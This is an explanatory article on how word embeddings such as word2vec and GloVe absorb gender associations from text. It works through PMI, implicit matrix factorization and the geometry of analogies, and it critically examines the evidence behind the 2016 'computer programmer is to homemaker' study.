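# How Word Embeddings Learn and Amplify Social Biases from Text

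## What is a word embedding, and what does it mean to call one biased?

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a corpus, a large body of text such as Wikipedia or a decade of newspaper articles, based only on which words appear near each other. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so software can calculate that "cherry" is close to "strawberry" and far from "digital". Embeddings of this kind became standard in language software after 2013.

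The procedure also picks up social habits. If writers put "nurse" near "she" more often than near "he", the numbers for "nurse" will reflect it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, looked up about two hundred names of professions in two embeddings, one built from Google News and one from web pages. Several professions were closer to "he" or to "she", and the pattern was consistent across the two embeddings. Researchers have argued since then about how to measure such leanings, and about whether an embedding only copies the associations in its corpus or strengthens some of them.

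### Meaning from context

In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trace the idea that a word's surroundings reveal its meaning to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear near the same words ("eye", "examined"). They illustrate the idea with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice, and has seen spinach and chard in similar contexts, will guess that it is a leafy green. English speakers sometimes call it water spinach.

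In 1957 the British linguist J.R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps," which Language Log's *Back to Bacon* calls the implicit slogan of language-model research. The American linguist Zellig Harris had been more exact in *Distributional Structure* (1954), where he defined the distribution of an element of language as the sum of all its environments. Textbooks usually cite the two men together, but Brunila and LaViolette's close reading in *What company do words keep?* found that their theories are distinct and in many ways divergent.

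Harris denied that vocabulary corresponds one-to-one with any independent classification of meaning; distribution and meaning overlap but are not identical. This matters for the study of bias because an embedding records distribution. It therefore captures the dictionary meaning of "nurse" along with whatever writers assume about who nurses are.

### From counts to vectors

Programs usually count a word's neighbours within a context window, a fixed number of words on either side of it. Jurafsky and Martin use four on each side for teaching; Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, used ten for a recent set of embeddings. Two words co-occur when one falls inside the other's window. Counting every co-occurrence in the corpus produces a large table with a row and a column for each word. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, "cherry" co-occurs 442 times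 with "pie" and twice with "computer", while "digital" co-occurs 5 times with "pie" and 1,670 times with "computer".

Each row of the table is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in space. Here is an invented table with only three columns:

| | hospital | she | he |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| surgeon | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| queen | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The standard way to compare two rows is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the arrows. One multiplies the rows entry by entry, adds up the results (this sum is the dot product), and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

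cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Arrows that point the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. "Nurse" and "surgeon" score 88/104, or 0.85, mostly because of the hospital column. "Nurse" and "queen" score 0.62, while "surgeon" and "queen" score 0.37. Neither job shares any hospital contexts with "queen", so this gap comes entirely from the pronouns. The lengths of the arrows don't affect the scores. If the corpus contained twice as much text about nurses and every number in the "nurse" row doubled, the scores would not change.

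Real tables have tens of thousands of columns, and most of the entries are zero. Modern methods replace each long row with a short one, often of 300 numbers, in which no single position has a readable label such as "hospital". Words with similar meanings still have similar rows. The Stanford NLP Group lists "frogs", "toad" and "litoria" (a genus of tree frogs) as the three nearest neighbours of "frog" in its embeddings.

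### What word2vec and GloVe learn to do

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google (2013) introduced two versions of word2vec in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. One predicts a missing word from the four words before it and the four after it. The other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. The predictions serve only to train the vectors, which are what people keep. During training, the program adjusts the vectors to improve its predictions, and words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors.

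Predicting a neighbour takes a lot of computation if the program has to score every word in a vocabulary of perhaps a million. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) reduced the computation with negative sampling, described in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. The program takes a pair of words that co-occur, adds a few words drawn at random (two to five are enough for a large corpus), and learns to tell the true neighbour from the random ones. Training raises the dot product between the word's vector and a second vector that represents the neighbour in its role as context, and lowers the corresponding dot product for each random word. Most of the theory of embedding bias concerns this version, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS).

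GloVe, from Stanford, starts from the finished table of counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, fit the vectors so that the dot product of two words, after a correction for each word, comes close to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. Their reasoning rests on ratios. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" about a twelfth as likely. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratio was close to one. So the ratio isolates whatever distinguishes ice from steam. Put "he" and "she" in their place and an occupation that writers treat as male or female will stand out just as "solid" does. Nothing in the arithmetic marks one case as physics and the other as convention. (Both methods turn out to compress closely related tables of co-occurrence statistics.)

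Such vectors spread quickly because they were fast to make and easy to reuse. Mikolov and colleagues reported that one machine could process more than 100 billion words in a day. An earlier kind of neural network, used for comparison in their first paper, had needed about eight weeks on a single processor for 320 million words. Nobody had to label the text by hand. The vectors could also be added and subtracted to find related words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Pennington and colleagues list document search, classification, question answering and parsing among the uses. The vectors help in such tasks because a program can apply what it has learned about one word to others with similar vectors. If it has learned from examples that "dreary" signals a bad review, it can infer that "gloomy" probably does too, even if "gloomy"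 was not in those examples.

Reuse also meant that one table of vectors, with all its associations, went into many programs whose makers had not built it. The Google News embedding, for example, was trained on about 100 billion words of text that was not public. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that outsiders therefore could not retrain the embedding and could only try to repair the finished vectors.

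Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, in which each word has one vector whatever the sentence, so the "mouse" that eats cheese and the "mouse" that moves a cursor share a vector. Later systems, beginning with models such as ELMo and BERT in the late 2010s, compute contextual embeddings, with a new vector for every use of a word, and today's language models work this way. Carlson and colleagues still recommend static vectors where data or computing power is limited and where researchers want to see what a model is doing. They trained new ones partly because the 2014 GloVe set had no entry for "covid". Static vectors also make bias simpler to study, since "nurse" has a single position and researchers can measure, for example, whether it is closer to "she" or "he".

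### Two routes to a close association

"Nurse" and "hospital" are associated because they often appear together. This is first-order association, and one can find it by counting. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives "Toronto" and "Melbourne" as an example of second-order association. Both are cities and appear with the same other words, so their vectors are close whether or not a text ever mentions them together. "Road" and "street" are an extreme case. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) cites studies of a large corpus which found that these near-synonyms almost never appear in the same window.

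For some years it was unclear whether SGNS picks up second-order association. *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2019) tested this on artificial text in which the experimenters controlled which words shared neighbours, and how indirectly. SGNS picked up the association, but pointwise mutual information, a direct score of how much more often two words co-occur than chance would predict, did not.

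This matters for gender because "nurse" can move towards "she" by either route. The two words may co-occur, or "nurse" may share neighbours with "she", "mother" and "daughter" in passages where no pronoun is near it. Rekabsaz and West (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, would measure bias by direct co-occurrence alone, because shared neighbours bring unrelated concepts into the measurement. That is reasonable for studying the corpus, but predicting what a program will do with the vectors requires counting both routes, because both shape the vectors it uses.

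### What "bias" can mean

In its most minimal sense, bias is any statistical association. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a word as unbiased with respect to a pair such as "male" and "female" if its entries for the two in the co-occurrence table are equal. "Door" might meet this definition, but "nurse" and "queen" do not, and the researchers deliberately do not distinguish between those two cases. The definition is useful for proving theorems but is a poor guide to what needs fixing, since nobody wants to remove gender from "queen".

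Critics of embeddings usually use "biased" more narrowly, for an association that matches a social stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues contrast "sister", which is female by definition, with "homemaker", which is female by stereotype. "Queen" and "nurse" differ in the same way, but the training method cannot distinguish them. In the invented table above, both words have a 6 under "she" and a 2 under "he", and the program has no other information. A real corpus may well contain indirect clues, since people write "male nurse" but hardly ever "male queen". But training rewards the program only for predicting neighbouring words, regardless of why they appear there.

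People therefore have to draw the line between definition and stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues reasoned that biases are cultural, so they hired crowd workers in the United States to judge which word pairs were stereotyped. Extending such judgements by machine is difficult. In a related project, the group started from a small hand-labelled set of words that are gendered by definition and trained a classifier to find the rest. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the resulting list wrongly included "wolf_cub" and omitted "godfather".

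Bias can also mean an association that causes harm, by denying someone an opportunity or by demeaning a group. Whether an embedding is biased in this sense depends partly on how it is used. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that uses an embedding to rank the web pages of graduate students. Two pages are identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. John's page ranks higher because computer-science terms lie closer to male names in the embedding. They say they did not know whether any mainstream search engine used embeddings at the time. The same association would do no harm in a program that sorts recipes, and a historian studying old attitudes might want to keep it.

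### Amplified compared with what?

An early paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), says that embeddings not only reflect gender stereotypes but "can also amplify them". *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) says that language models in general often amplify the bias in their training data. Amplification has to be measured against a baseline, and researchers have used at least three.

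Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender associations of words in Wikipedia with those in SGNS vectors trained on it, using a scale where zero is neutral and negative numbers lean female. "Nurse" scored −0.190 in the corpus and −1.047 in the embedding. But two hundred randomly chosen neutral words were, on average, no more gendered in the embedding than in the corpus, so even in this one comparison, whether the embedding amplified bias depended on the word.

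One can compare an embedding with the world, for instance with the share of women in each occupation. Rekabsaz and West correlated gender leanings in text with US job market statistics, and their direct measure consistently gave a higher correlation than the usual measure based on vector similarity. A high correlation means that occupations that lean female in the text tend to have a higher share of women. It would be just as high if every leaning in the text were twice as strong, so correlation alone cannot detect exaggeration.

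Or one can compare an application's output with the data that trained it. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a method of this kind that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2017. It begins with a simple score, where c counts how often a word occurs with each gender:

b(word, man) = c(word, man) / (c(word, man) + c(word, woman))

A score above 0.5 leans male. In an invented example, the training data show "nurse" with 30 men and 70 women, a score of 0.30. If the trained program produces 15 men and 85 women when given new material, the score drops to 0.15, and the program has amplified the bias in its training data.

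These comparisons can give different answers about the same system. Suppose one could read a percentage off an embedding. Women hold 60 percent of the jobs in some occupation, and the corpus uses "she" in 80 percent of the sentences about it. An embedding that preserves the 80 percent exactly does not amplify the imbalance in its corpus, but it does overstate women's share of the jobs. A program that uses this embedding and always picks the likelier pronoun will write "she" every time, so it amplifies the imbalance in the corpus even though the embedding does not. If the corpus had instead used "she" in only 52 percent of those sentences, an embedding that raised the figure to 58 percent would exaggerate the corpus but come closer to women's actual share of the jobs.

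## How does a corpus turn into vectors that solve analogies?

Common words appear near many other words, so raw counts of how often two words appear together can mislead. In an invented corpus, "nurse" appears 60 times near "she" and 20 times near "he", a ratio of 3 to 1. But the corpus contains "she" 10,000 times and "he" 30,000 times, so "nurse" appears near 60 of every 10,000 uses of "she" and about 6.7 of every 10,000 uses of "he", a ratio of 9 to 1. The raw counts understate the association between "nurse" and "she" because "he" is three times as common in the corpus.

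Pointwise mutual information (PMI) makes this correction for every pair of words:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x, y) is the share of all co-occurring pairs in the corpus that consist of x and y, while P(x) and P(y) are the shares that involve each word. If words were placed at random, the top and bottom of the fraction would be equal and the score would be zero. The score is positive when two words co-occur more often than chance would predict and negative when they co-occur less often.

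Suppose the invented corpus has 10 million co-occurring pairs, 20,000 of which involve "nurse", and each use of a pronoun counts as one pair. By chance, "nurse" would occur with "she" 20 times and with "he" 60 times. It actually occurs with "she" 60 times, three times the chance count, and with "he" 20 times, a third of the chance count. The natural logarithms of these ratios give scores of +1.10 and −1.10, and the gap between them is 2.20, the logarithm of 9. The gap doesn't depend on the size of the corpus or on how common "nurse" is, since both cancel in the subtraction.

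The PMI of two words that never co-occur is log 0, or minus infinity, and most pairs of words never co-occur. A common fix, positive PMI, replaces every negative score with zero. This has some intuitive support, since people easily think of "snow" as something that goes with "Canada" but rarely think of "desert" as something that doesn't.

### The table behind word2vec

SGNS never calculates PMI. As the previous section described, it learns to tell true neighbours from random words. For one observed pair, a word with vector w and a neighbour with context vector c, training tries to make this quantity large:

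log σ(w · c) + k × average of log σ(−w · n)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Here k is the number of random words per true neighbour, and n is the context vector of a random word. The full objective sums this expression over every co-occurring pair in the corpus.

Now collect all the terms that involve "nurse" and "she". With k = 5, the program meets the pair 60 times as a true pair. It also meets it about 100 times as a random one, because random draws produce the pair at the chance rate of 20, five times over. The best available answer to "is this pair real?" is therefore 60 out of 160, or 0.375. The dot product that gives this probability is −0.51, which is log 3 minus log 5. For "nurse" and "he" there are 20 true pairs and 300 random ones, and the best dot product is −2.71, or log ⅓ minus log 5. In general the best value is

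w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved this for the whole vocabulary. If the word vectors are stacked into one narrow table and the context vectors into another, the dot products between them fill a large square table. SGNS searches for two narrow tables whose product is the PMI table shifted by log k. It never builds the PMI table itself, so the factorization is "implicit." The shift is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect comparisons, and the gap between "she" and "he" is still 2.20.

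GloVe works on the table of counts directly. It minimises

J = Σ f(X) × (w · c + b + b′ − log X)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of words, X is the number of times the pair co-occurs, and b and b′ are one adjustable correction for each word. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 above that. A pair that co-occurs once has a weight of about 0.03, and "nurse" with "she", at 60, has 0.68. Pairs that never co-occur have a weight of zero and drop out, so GloVe avoids the logarithm of zero. SGNS, in contrast, keeps meeting such pairs among its random draws and pushes their dot products down.

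The logarithm of a count equals the PMI plus the logarithms of the two words' frequencies, minus a constant. If the corrections b and b′ absorb the frequencies, what remains for the dot product is PMI again. Pennington and colleagues arrived at their formula from the other end, through ratios like those for ice and steam. The simplest rule that makes differences between vectors encode such ratios is

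(w₁ − w₂) · c = log [ P(c | word 1) / P(c | word 2) ]

With "she" and "he" as the two words and "nurse" as the context, the right-hand side is the logarithm of 9. So the arrow from "he" to "she" has a dot product of 2.2 with "nurse", and the corpus's ratio of 9 to 1 has become a fact of geometry. (Strictly, this holds for the vector that represents "nurse" in its role as a context word.)

### Too few dimensions for the whole table

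All of this assumes that the vectors are long enough. *InfiniteWalk* (2020), a paper on network embeddings, points out that the proof for SGNS needs at least as many dimensions as there are words, which is more than anyone uses. Levy and Goldberg's own experiment on Wikipedia had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so the PMI table had nearly 36 billion cells. Embeddings with 500 dimensions have about 190 million adjustable numbers, or one for every 190 cells.

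With so few numbers, the dot products can't all take their best values. When training moves the vector of "nurse" to correct its dot product with "she", its dot products with thousands of other words also change. When Levy and Goldberg used five random words per neighbour, SGNS with 500 dimensions ended 36 percent away from the best possible value of its objective, and with 1,000 dimensions it ended 7 percent away.

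A single dimension gives each word in the vocabulary one score and fills each cell of the table with the product of two words' scores. If "nurse" has a score of 1.1, "she" a score of 1 and "he" a score of −1, the products are +1.1 for "nurse" and "she" and −1.1 for "nurse" and "he", which are the two PMI values calculated above. An embedding with 300 dimensions fills each cell with the sum of 300 such products.

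A pattern is worth keeping if it improves many cells at once, as gender does by affecting pronouns, first names, kinship terms and many occupations. A quirk that concerns only two words would use up a whole dimension to correct one cell. Training therefore tends to keep the broad regularities of a corpus and lose the isolated facts. This does not settle whether the leftover errors also exaggerate a given association.

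Levy and Goldberg also showed that SGNS penalizes a mistake on a frequent pair more heavily than one on a rare pair. Their result left open which patterns survive. Keeping the patterns that give the closest least-squares fit to the PMI table produces poor embeddings, because the scores of rare pairs approach minus infinity and the fit uses its few dimensions to match them.

### The strongest patterns come first

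Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this question for a close approximation of word2vec. They replaced its objective with a polynomial that matches it well while the dot products between vectors are small, and weighted every pair of words equally. They also gave each word one vector for both its roles, started training from very small random vectors, and treated training as continuous rather than as a series of discrete steps.

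Under these conditions the problem becomes an ordinary least-squares fit, but to a different table:

M = (P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)) / ½(P(x, y) + P(x)P(y))

When two words co-occur at nearly the chance rate, M is almost the same as PMI. Further from chance, M is less extreme. "Nurse" scores +1 with "she" and −1 with "he", close to the earlier +1.10 and −1.10, but a pair that never co-occurs scores −2 instead of minus infinity. Every cell stays between −2 and 2, so rare pairs can't dominate the fit.

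The equations then have an exact solution. Any symmetric table such as M splits into independent patterns (eigenvectors), each with a strength (its eigenvalue). During training, the embedding learns these patterns one at a time, strongest first. Each pattern's contribution to the embedding stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off, and a pattern with twice the strength takes roughly half as long to appear. An embedding with 200 dimensions ends up with the 200 strongest patterns. An embedding whose training stops early resembles one with fewer dimensions.

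The researchers compared this simplified model with word2vec on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The test was a standard set of analogy questions:

| How the vectors were made | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| word2vec (SGNS) | 68.0% |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% |
| Least-squares fit to M | 66.3% |
| Least-squares fit to positive PMI | 50.6% |
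| Least-squares fit to PMI | 8.4% |

A direct fit to M took about ten minutes on a home graphics card and nearly matched word2vec. This is good evidence that a short embedding compresses M rather than the raw PMI table. The patterns that emerged were broad topics, starting with biography, then government, then geography, with warfare around tenth. By the hundredth pattern, the nearest words no longer had an obvious theme. The ten words closest to word2vec's biography pattern were surnames and first names, including Scott, Gary, Frank, Michael and David, and none was unmistakably female.

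The simplified model only approximates word2vec. In word2vec, the patterns mix slightly as they develop, and the usual way of drawing random words doesn't satisfy the equal-weights condition. Karkada and colleagues also didn't test GloVe or the largest embeddings. Still, the simplified model and word2vec learned nearly the same patterns in nearly the same order, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

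### Why the parallelogram closes

An analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" corresponds to four vectors at the corners of a parallelogram. The reason lies in ratios of neighbours. Here are invented figures for how often five words appear among every 10,000 neighbours of six others:

| | man | woman | king | queen | doctor | nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 90 | 30 | 120 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
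| her | 30 | 90 | 40 | 120 | 20 | 60 |
| throne | 1 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| hospital | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| prescribed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 3 |

"His" is three times as common near "king" as near "queen", and also three times as common near "man" as near "woman". For "throne" both ratios are 1, because kings and queens have thrones and men and women in general don't. In each row the ratio for king and queen matches the ratio for man and woman. Written for any neighbour x, the condition is

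p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

Taking logarithms turns the divisions into subtractions. Since PMI(x, king) is the logarithm of p(x | king) / p(x), and the p(x) terms cancel, the condition becomes

PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, man) + PMI(x, woman) ≈ PMI(x, queen)

This holds for every x that satisfies the condition on ratios, so the whole PMI row for "queen" is approximately the row for "king" minus the row for "man" plus the row for "woman".

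In an SGNS embedding, a word's PMI with x is the dot product of the word's vector with the context vector of x, plus log k. The log k terms cancel because two are added and two subtracted, so the vector king − man + woman − queen has a dot product of about zero with the context vector of every such x. Those context vectors point in so many directions that only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with all of them, so king − man + woman = queen. When the ratios match only roughly, the sum is near "queen" instead of exactly equal to it.

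The same steps apply to doctor − man + woman. Multiplying the "doctor" column of the table by the "woman" column and dividing by the "man" column gives 20 for "his", 60 for "her", 1 for "throne" and 80 for "hospital", the same figures as for "nurse". The 3 to 1 ratio between "doctor" and "nurse" in the "his" row comes from writers' assumptions about who holds these jobs, and it affects the calculation just as the ratio between "king" and "queen" does.

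The last row doesn't match. Doctors prescribe more than nurses do, but men don't prescribe more than women, so the calculation gives 12 where "nurse" has 3. With many such rows, the result moves farther from "nurse", and another word may be nearer. A real corpus has tens of thousands of rows, and the outcome depends on all of them.

### Why should the ratios match?

The derivation attributes the parallelogram to matching ratios, but it doesn't explain why the ratios match or how closely they must match when the embedding has few dimensions.

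Arora and colleagues' *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2016) treats a text as a random walk through a space of meanings, in which the words that appear at each step lie close to the walk's position. The argument requires word vectors to spread evenly in every direction. All the patterns in the PMI table would then have the same strength, but measurements on Wikipedia show a wide range of strengths. A 2019 proof by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst requires the four words of an analogy to lie in one plane, which critics also consider a strong assumption.

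Allen and Hospedales proposed a different account in *Analogies Explained* (2019), based on paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the words that appear around one full set follow the same distribution as those around the other. "King" and "woman" together should then have the same distribution of surrounding words as "man" and "queen" together. Allen and Hospedales showed that the error in the analogy equation splits into a part that measures how badly the paraphrase fails and parts that measure dependence between the words within each set. *InfiniteWalk* credits them with explaining analogies without the strong assumptions of random-walk models.

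Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, looked for the paraphrases in 100 million characters of Wikipedia, using a window of five words. Only 16 percent of the pairs they needed, such as "king" with "woman", appeared together in a window. For pairs that did, they ranked the supposed paraphrase against every other pair formed from the 10,000 most common words. If paraphrase explained the analogies, that pair should have ranked near the top, but its average rank was worse than one million in 29 of 30 categories of analogy.

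Some of that failure must be noise, because three words rarely appear together within one narrow window in a corpus of this size. Allen and Hospedales had limited their claim to windows wide enough for all the counts to exist. But word2vec, trained on the same text with the same narrow window, scored about as well as expected on the analogies, so it evidently didn't depend on the paraphrases. The condition on ratios doesn't depend on them either, since it compares the neighbours of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" separately and never requires two of the words to appear together.

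### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) offer a reason for the match in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. Drawing on psychological experiments in which people describe words by lists of features, they model each word as a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not royal and masculine or feminine, coded as +1 and −1. They mainly assume that each attribute affects which words appear near it in text independently of the other attributes. They also assume at first that every combination of attributes exists as a word.

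Independence means that the effects multiply. In the simplest version, two words co-occur 1 + s times as often if they agree on an attribute of strength s, and 1 − s times as often if they disagree. Multiplying these factors over all the attributes gives how much more often than chance the two words co-occur. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so dividing p(x | king) by p(x | queen) cancels every factor except the one for gender. Dividing p(x | man) by p(x | woman) leaves the same factor, so the two ratios are exactly equal.

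PMI is a logarithm, so it turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. Apart from a constant, each term is the product of the two words' +1 or −1 values and a number that depends on s. One can therefore write each word's vector as its own list of attributes, with each entry stretched according to how strongly that attribute influences the text. If the order is (royal, masculine), then before stretching

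king − man + woman = (+1, +1) − (−1, +1) + (−1, −1) = (+1, −1) = queen

In the model, analogies hold exactly for the PMI table, however strong or weak the attributes are. A few dimensions are enough because a PMI table built from eight attributes contains at most nine patterns, however large the vocabulary. Compressing the plain ratios P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) without taking logarithms gives nearly exact analogies only when the attributes are weak and similar in strength, and the embedding has at most one more dimension than there are attributes.

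Real vocabularies lack most combinations of attributes. In a simulation with twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept 15 percent of the words at random, which removed more than 97 percent of the table, and they added noise to the remaining cells. The embedding still solved analogies well once it had at least twelve dimensions. The model also explains why analogies survive the deletion of the word pairs they involve, a finding that puzzled earlier researchers.

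Korchinski's group then built embeddings from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and tested them on the 19,544 analogy questions that Mikolov's group had published, which fall into 13 families. As the model predicts, accuracy rose with the number of dimensions, and it was higher for the logarithmic table than for the plain one. The logarithm did poorly in Karkada and colleagues' test, where PMI scored 8.4 percent. One difference is that Korchinski's group added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm. A pair that never co-occurs then scores −4.6 instead of minus infinity, so rare pairs have much less influence on the fit. Together, the results indicate that the logarithm helps only if something limits that influence.

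The model simplifies a lot, as its creators acknowledge. "Bank", for example, has several meanings, each with its own neighbouring words. Occupations also fit awkwardly, because writers treat "nurse" as mostly female and an attribute that must be either +1 or −1 can't represent a tendency.

### Scales, family trees and language models

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, part of the same group (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) moved from yes-or-no attributes to continuous ones, studying words that have a position on a scale, such as months, years and places. They found that how often two months co-occur depends mainly on the time between them. From this they derived that the month vectors must form a circle and the vectors for historical years an open curve, and Wikipedia embeddings have these shapes. Many other words contribute to the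 shapes, since "ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". Their examples don't include gender or occupations, but the mathematics allows for words with intermediate positions on a scale.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, did the same for categories within categories. They took their trees of concepts from WordNet, a dictionary database in which an owl is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. Words that are close in the tree co-occur more often. The strongest co-occurrence patterns must therefore separate the broadest groups, such as plants and animals, while weaker ones separate narrower groups, such as birds and fish. Word2vec embeddings have this structure.

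Both papers also found the shapes they predicted inside large language models, which learn by predicting the next word or word fragment. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gave a theoretical reason to expect some resemblance. It analysed a simplified model of such training and found that this training also implicitly compresses a table, which records which words ever follow which stretches of text. The model again learns the strongest patterns first.

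### How parallel are the arrows?

In real embeddings, arrows for the same relation, such as "man" to "woman" and "king" to "queen", are much less closely aligned than the parallel arrows usually drawn in diagrams. Fournier and Dunbar cite earlier measurements in which such arrows were closer to perpendicular than to parallel, although they were more closely aligned than arrows between unmatched words.

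Karkada and colleagues examined such arrows in their 2025 study, mainly with verb forms such as "went" and "going". Each arrow behaved like a shared arrow plus random noise of its own. The shared part came from a handful of the strongest patterns. As the embedding gained dimensions, it first captured more of the shared part and later mostly added noise. Analogy scores were higher for relations whose shared part was strong relative to the noise.

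More training doesn't necessarily straighten the arrows. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved a small case with two yes-or-no concepts, shape and colour, in a simple network that learns to produce given outputs. The arrow from circle to square may differ between red objects and blue ones, because the combination of shape and colour has an effect of its own. Let ν be the strength of that combined effect divided by the strength of shape alone, measured once in the inputs and once in the desired outputs. After long training, the cosine similarity of the two arrows is

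(1 − √(ν_in × ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in × ν_out))

If both values of ν are 0.25, the similarity levels off at 0.6. It reaches 1 only if the combined effect is absent from the inputs or from the outputs. Word2vec learns from a different task, so the formula doesn't directly apply, but words can have combined effects too. For example, "queen" can also mean a rock band, a chess piece or a kind of bee, and none of these meanings is part of the difference between a man and a woman.

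The arrow from one word to the other in a gendered pair, such as "he" to "she", reflects gender and whatever else distinguishes the two words. Averaging the arrows from several pairs cancels some of this noise but keeps any other difference that all the pairs share.

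## Do the famous sexist analogies show what they seem to show?

The best-known evidence of bias in word embeddings, the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker," is weak. Bolukbasi's group put it in the title of a 2016 paper, and other researchers and popular articles have repeated analogies like it since. The paper's measurements of where occupations lie in the embedding are better evidence, though they also depend on choices the researchers made.

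### Ten word pairs and one direction

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* examines Google's word2vec vectors for 3 million words and phrases from Google News. The researchers took the 50,000 most frequent entries and discarded any that were long or contained capitals, digits or punctuation, which left 26,377. They also scaled every vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two words' vectors equals their cosine similarity.

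To find a gender direction, they chose ten pairs of words: three pairs of pronouns, such as she/he, one pair of first names (Mary/John), and six other pairs, such as woman/man, mother/father and gal/guy. A single pair is unreliable because "man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation. For each pair, they subtracted the midpoint of the two vectors from each vector. They then calculated the direction along which the resulting differences vary most (the first principal component), which accounted for most of the variation. Ten random vectors have no dominant direction of this kind.

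The dot product of a word's vector with the gender direction measures how far the word leans towards female or male. For 327 occupations, the average size of the lean was 0.08, where 1 would mean that the vector lay entirely along the gender direction.

For the analogies and for a ranking of occupations, however, the group used only the arrow between "he" and "she", because both words are frequent and have few other meanings. "Homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" were at the female end of the ranking, and "maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher" were at the male end. Crowd workers in the United States separately rated how stereotypically male or female the occupations were, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the positions in the embedding. As in the group's earlier paper, GloVe vectors from web pages gave a similar ranking, with a correlation of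 0.81.

### Letting the program choose the pairs

In an ordinary analogy question, a person supplies three words and the program finds the fourth. Bolukbasi's group supplied only "she" and "he" and had the program search for pairs x and y that differ in the same way. Each pair received the score

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the arrow between x and y runs parallel to the one between "he" and "she". The condition on |x − y| limits the distance between the two words. For vectors of length 1, it requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Without this limit, the best female partner for almost any word is "her", because the main difference between "her" and a random word is that "her" is more feminine. The limit restricts the search to pairs of words that people can sensibly compare, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

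Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. According to the paper, 72 pairs, including queen/king and waitress/waiter, received at least five votes for "appropriate", and 29 received at least five for "stereotyped". But the table of votes in the appendix lists 38 pairs with at least five votes for "stereotyped" and 29 with at least six. The share of stereotyped pairs is therefore 25 percent at the paper's stated threshold and 19 percent with a strict majority.

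All ten workers called midwife/doctor a stereotype, and nine said the same of sewing/carpentry and of nurse/surgeon. Some pairs fell into both groups, such as hairdresser/barber, which six workers found appropriate and five found stereotyped. Many others fell into neither, such as pink/red and kinda/guy. In their earlier workshop paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected judgements on the top 1,000 pairs, of which 21 percent were rated "stereotypical" and 32 percent "nonsensical".

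The instructions gave workers "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as a sample stereotype, so the near-unanimous votes on midwife/doctor and nurse/surgeon were partly prompted and are weaker evidence. The sample would not have influenced the votes on sewing and carpentry.

### Softball, football and the receptionist

Gender can also affect how close two words are when neither refers to men or women. Bolukbasi's group called this indirect bias. For example, they ranked occupations along the line from "football" to "softball". The five nearest the softball end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Footballer and businessman were at the football end.

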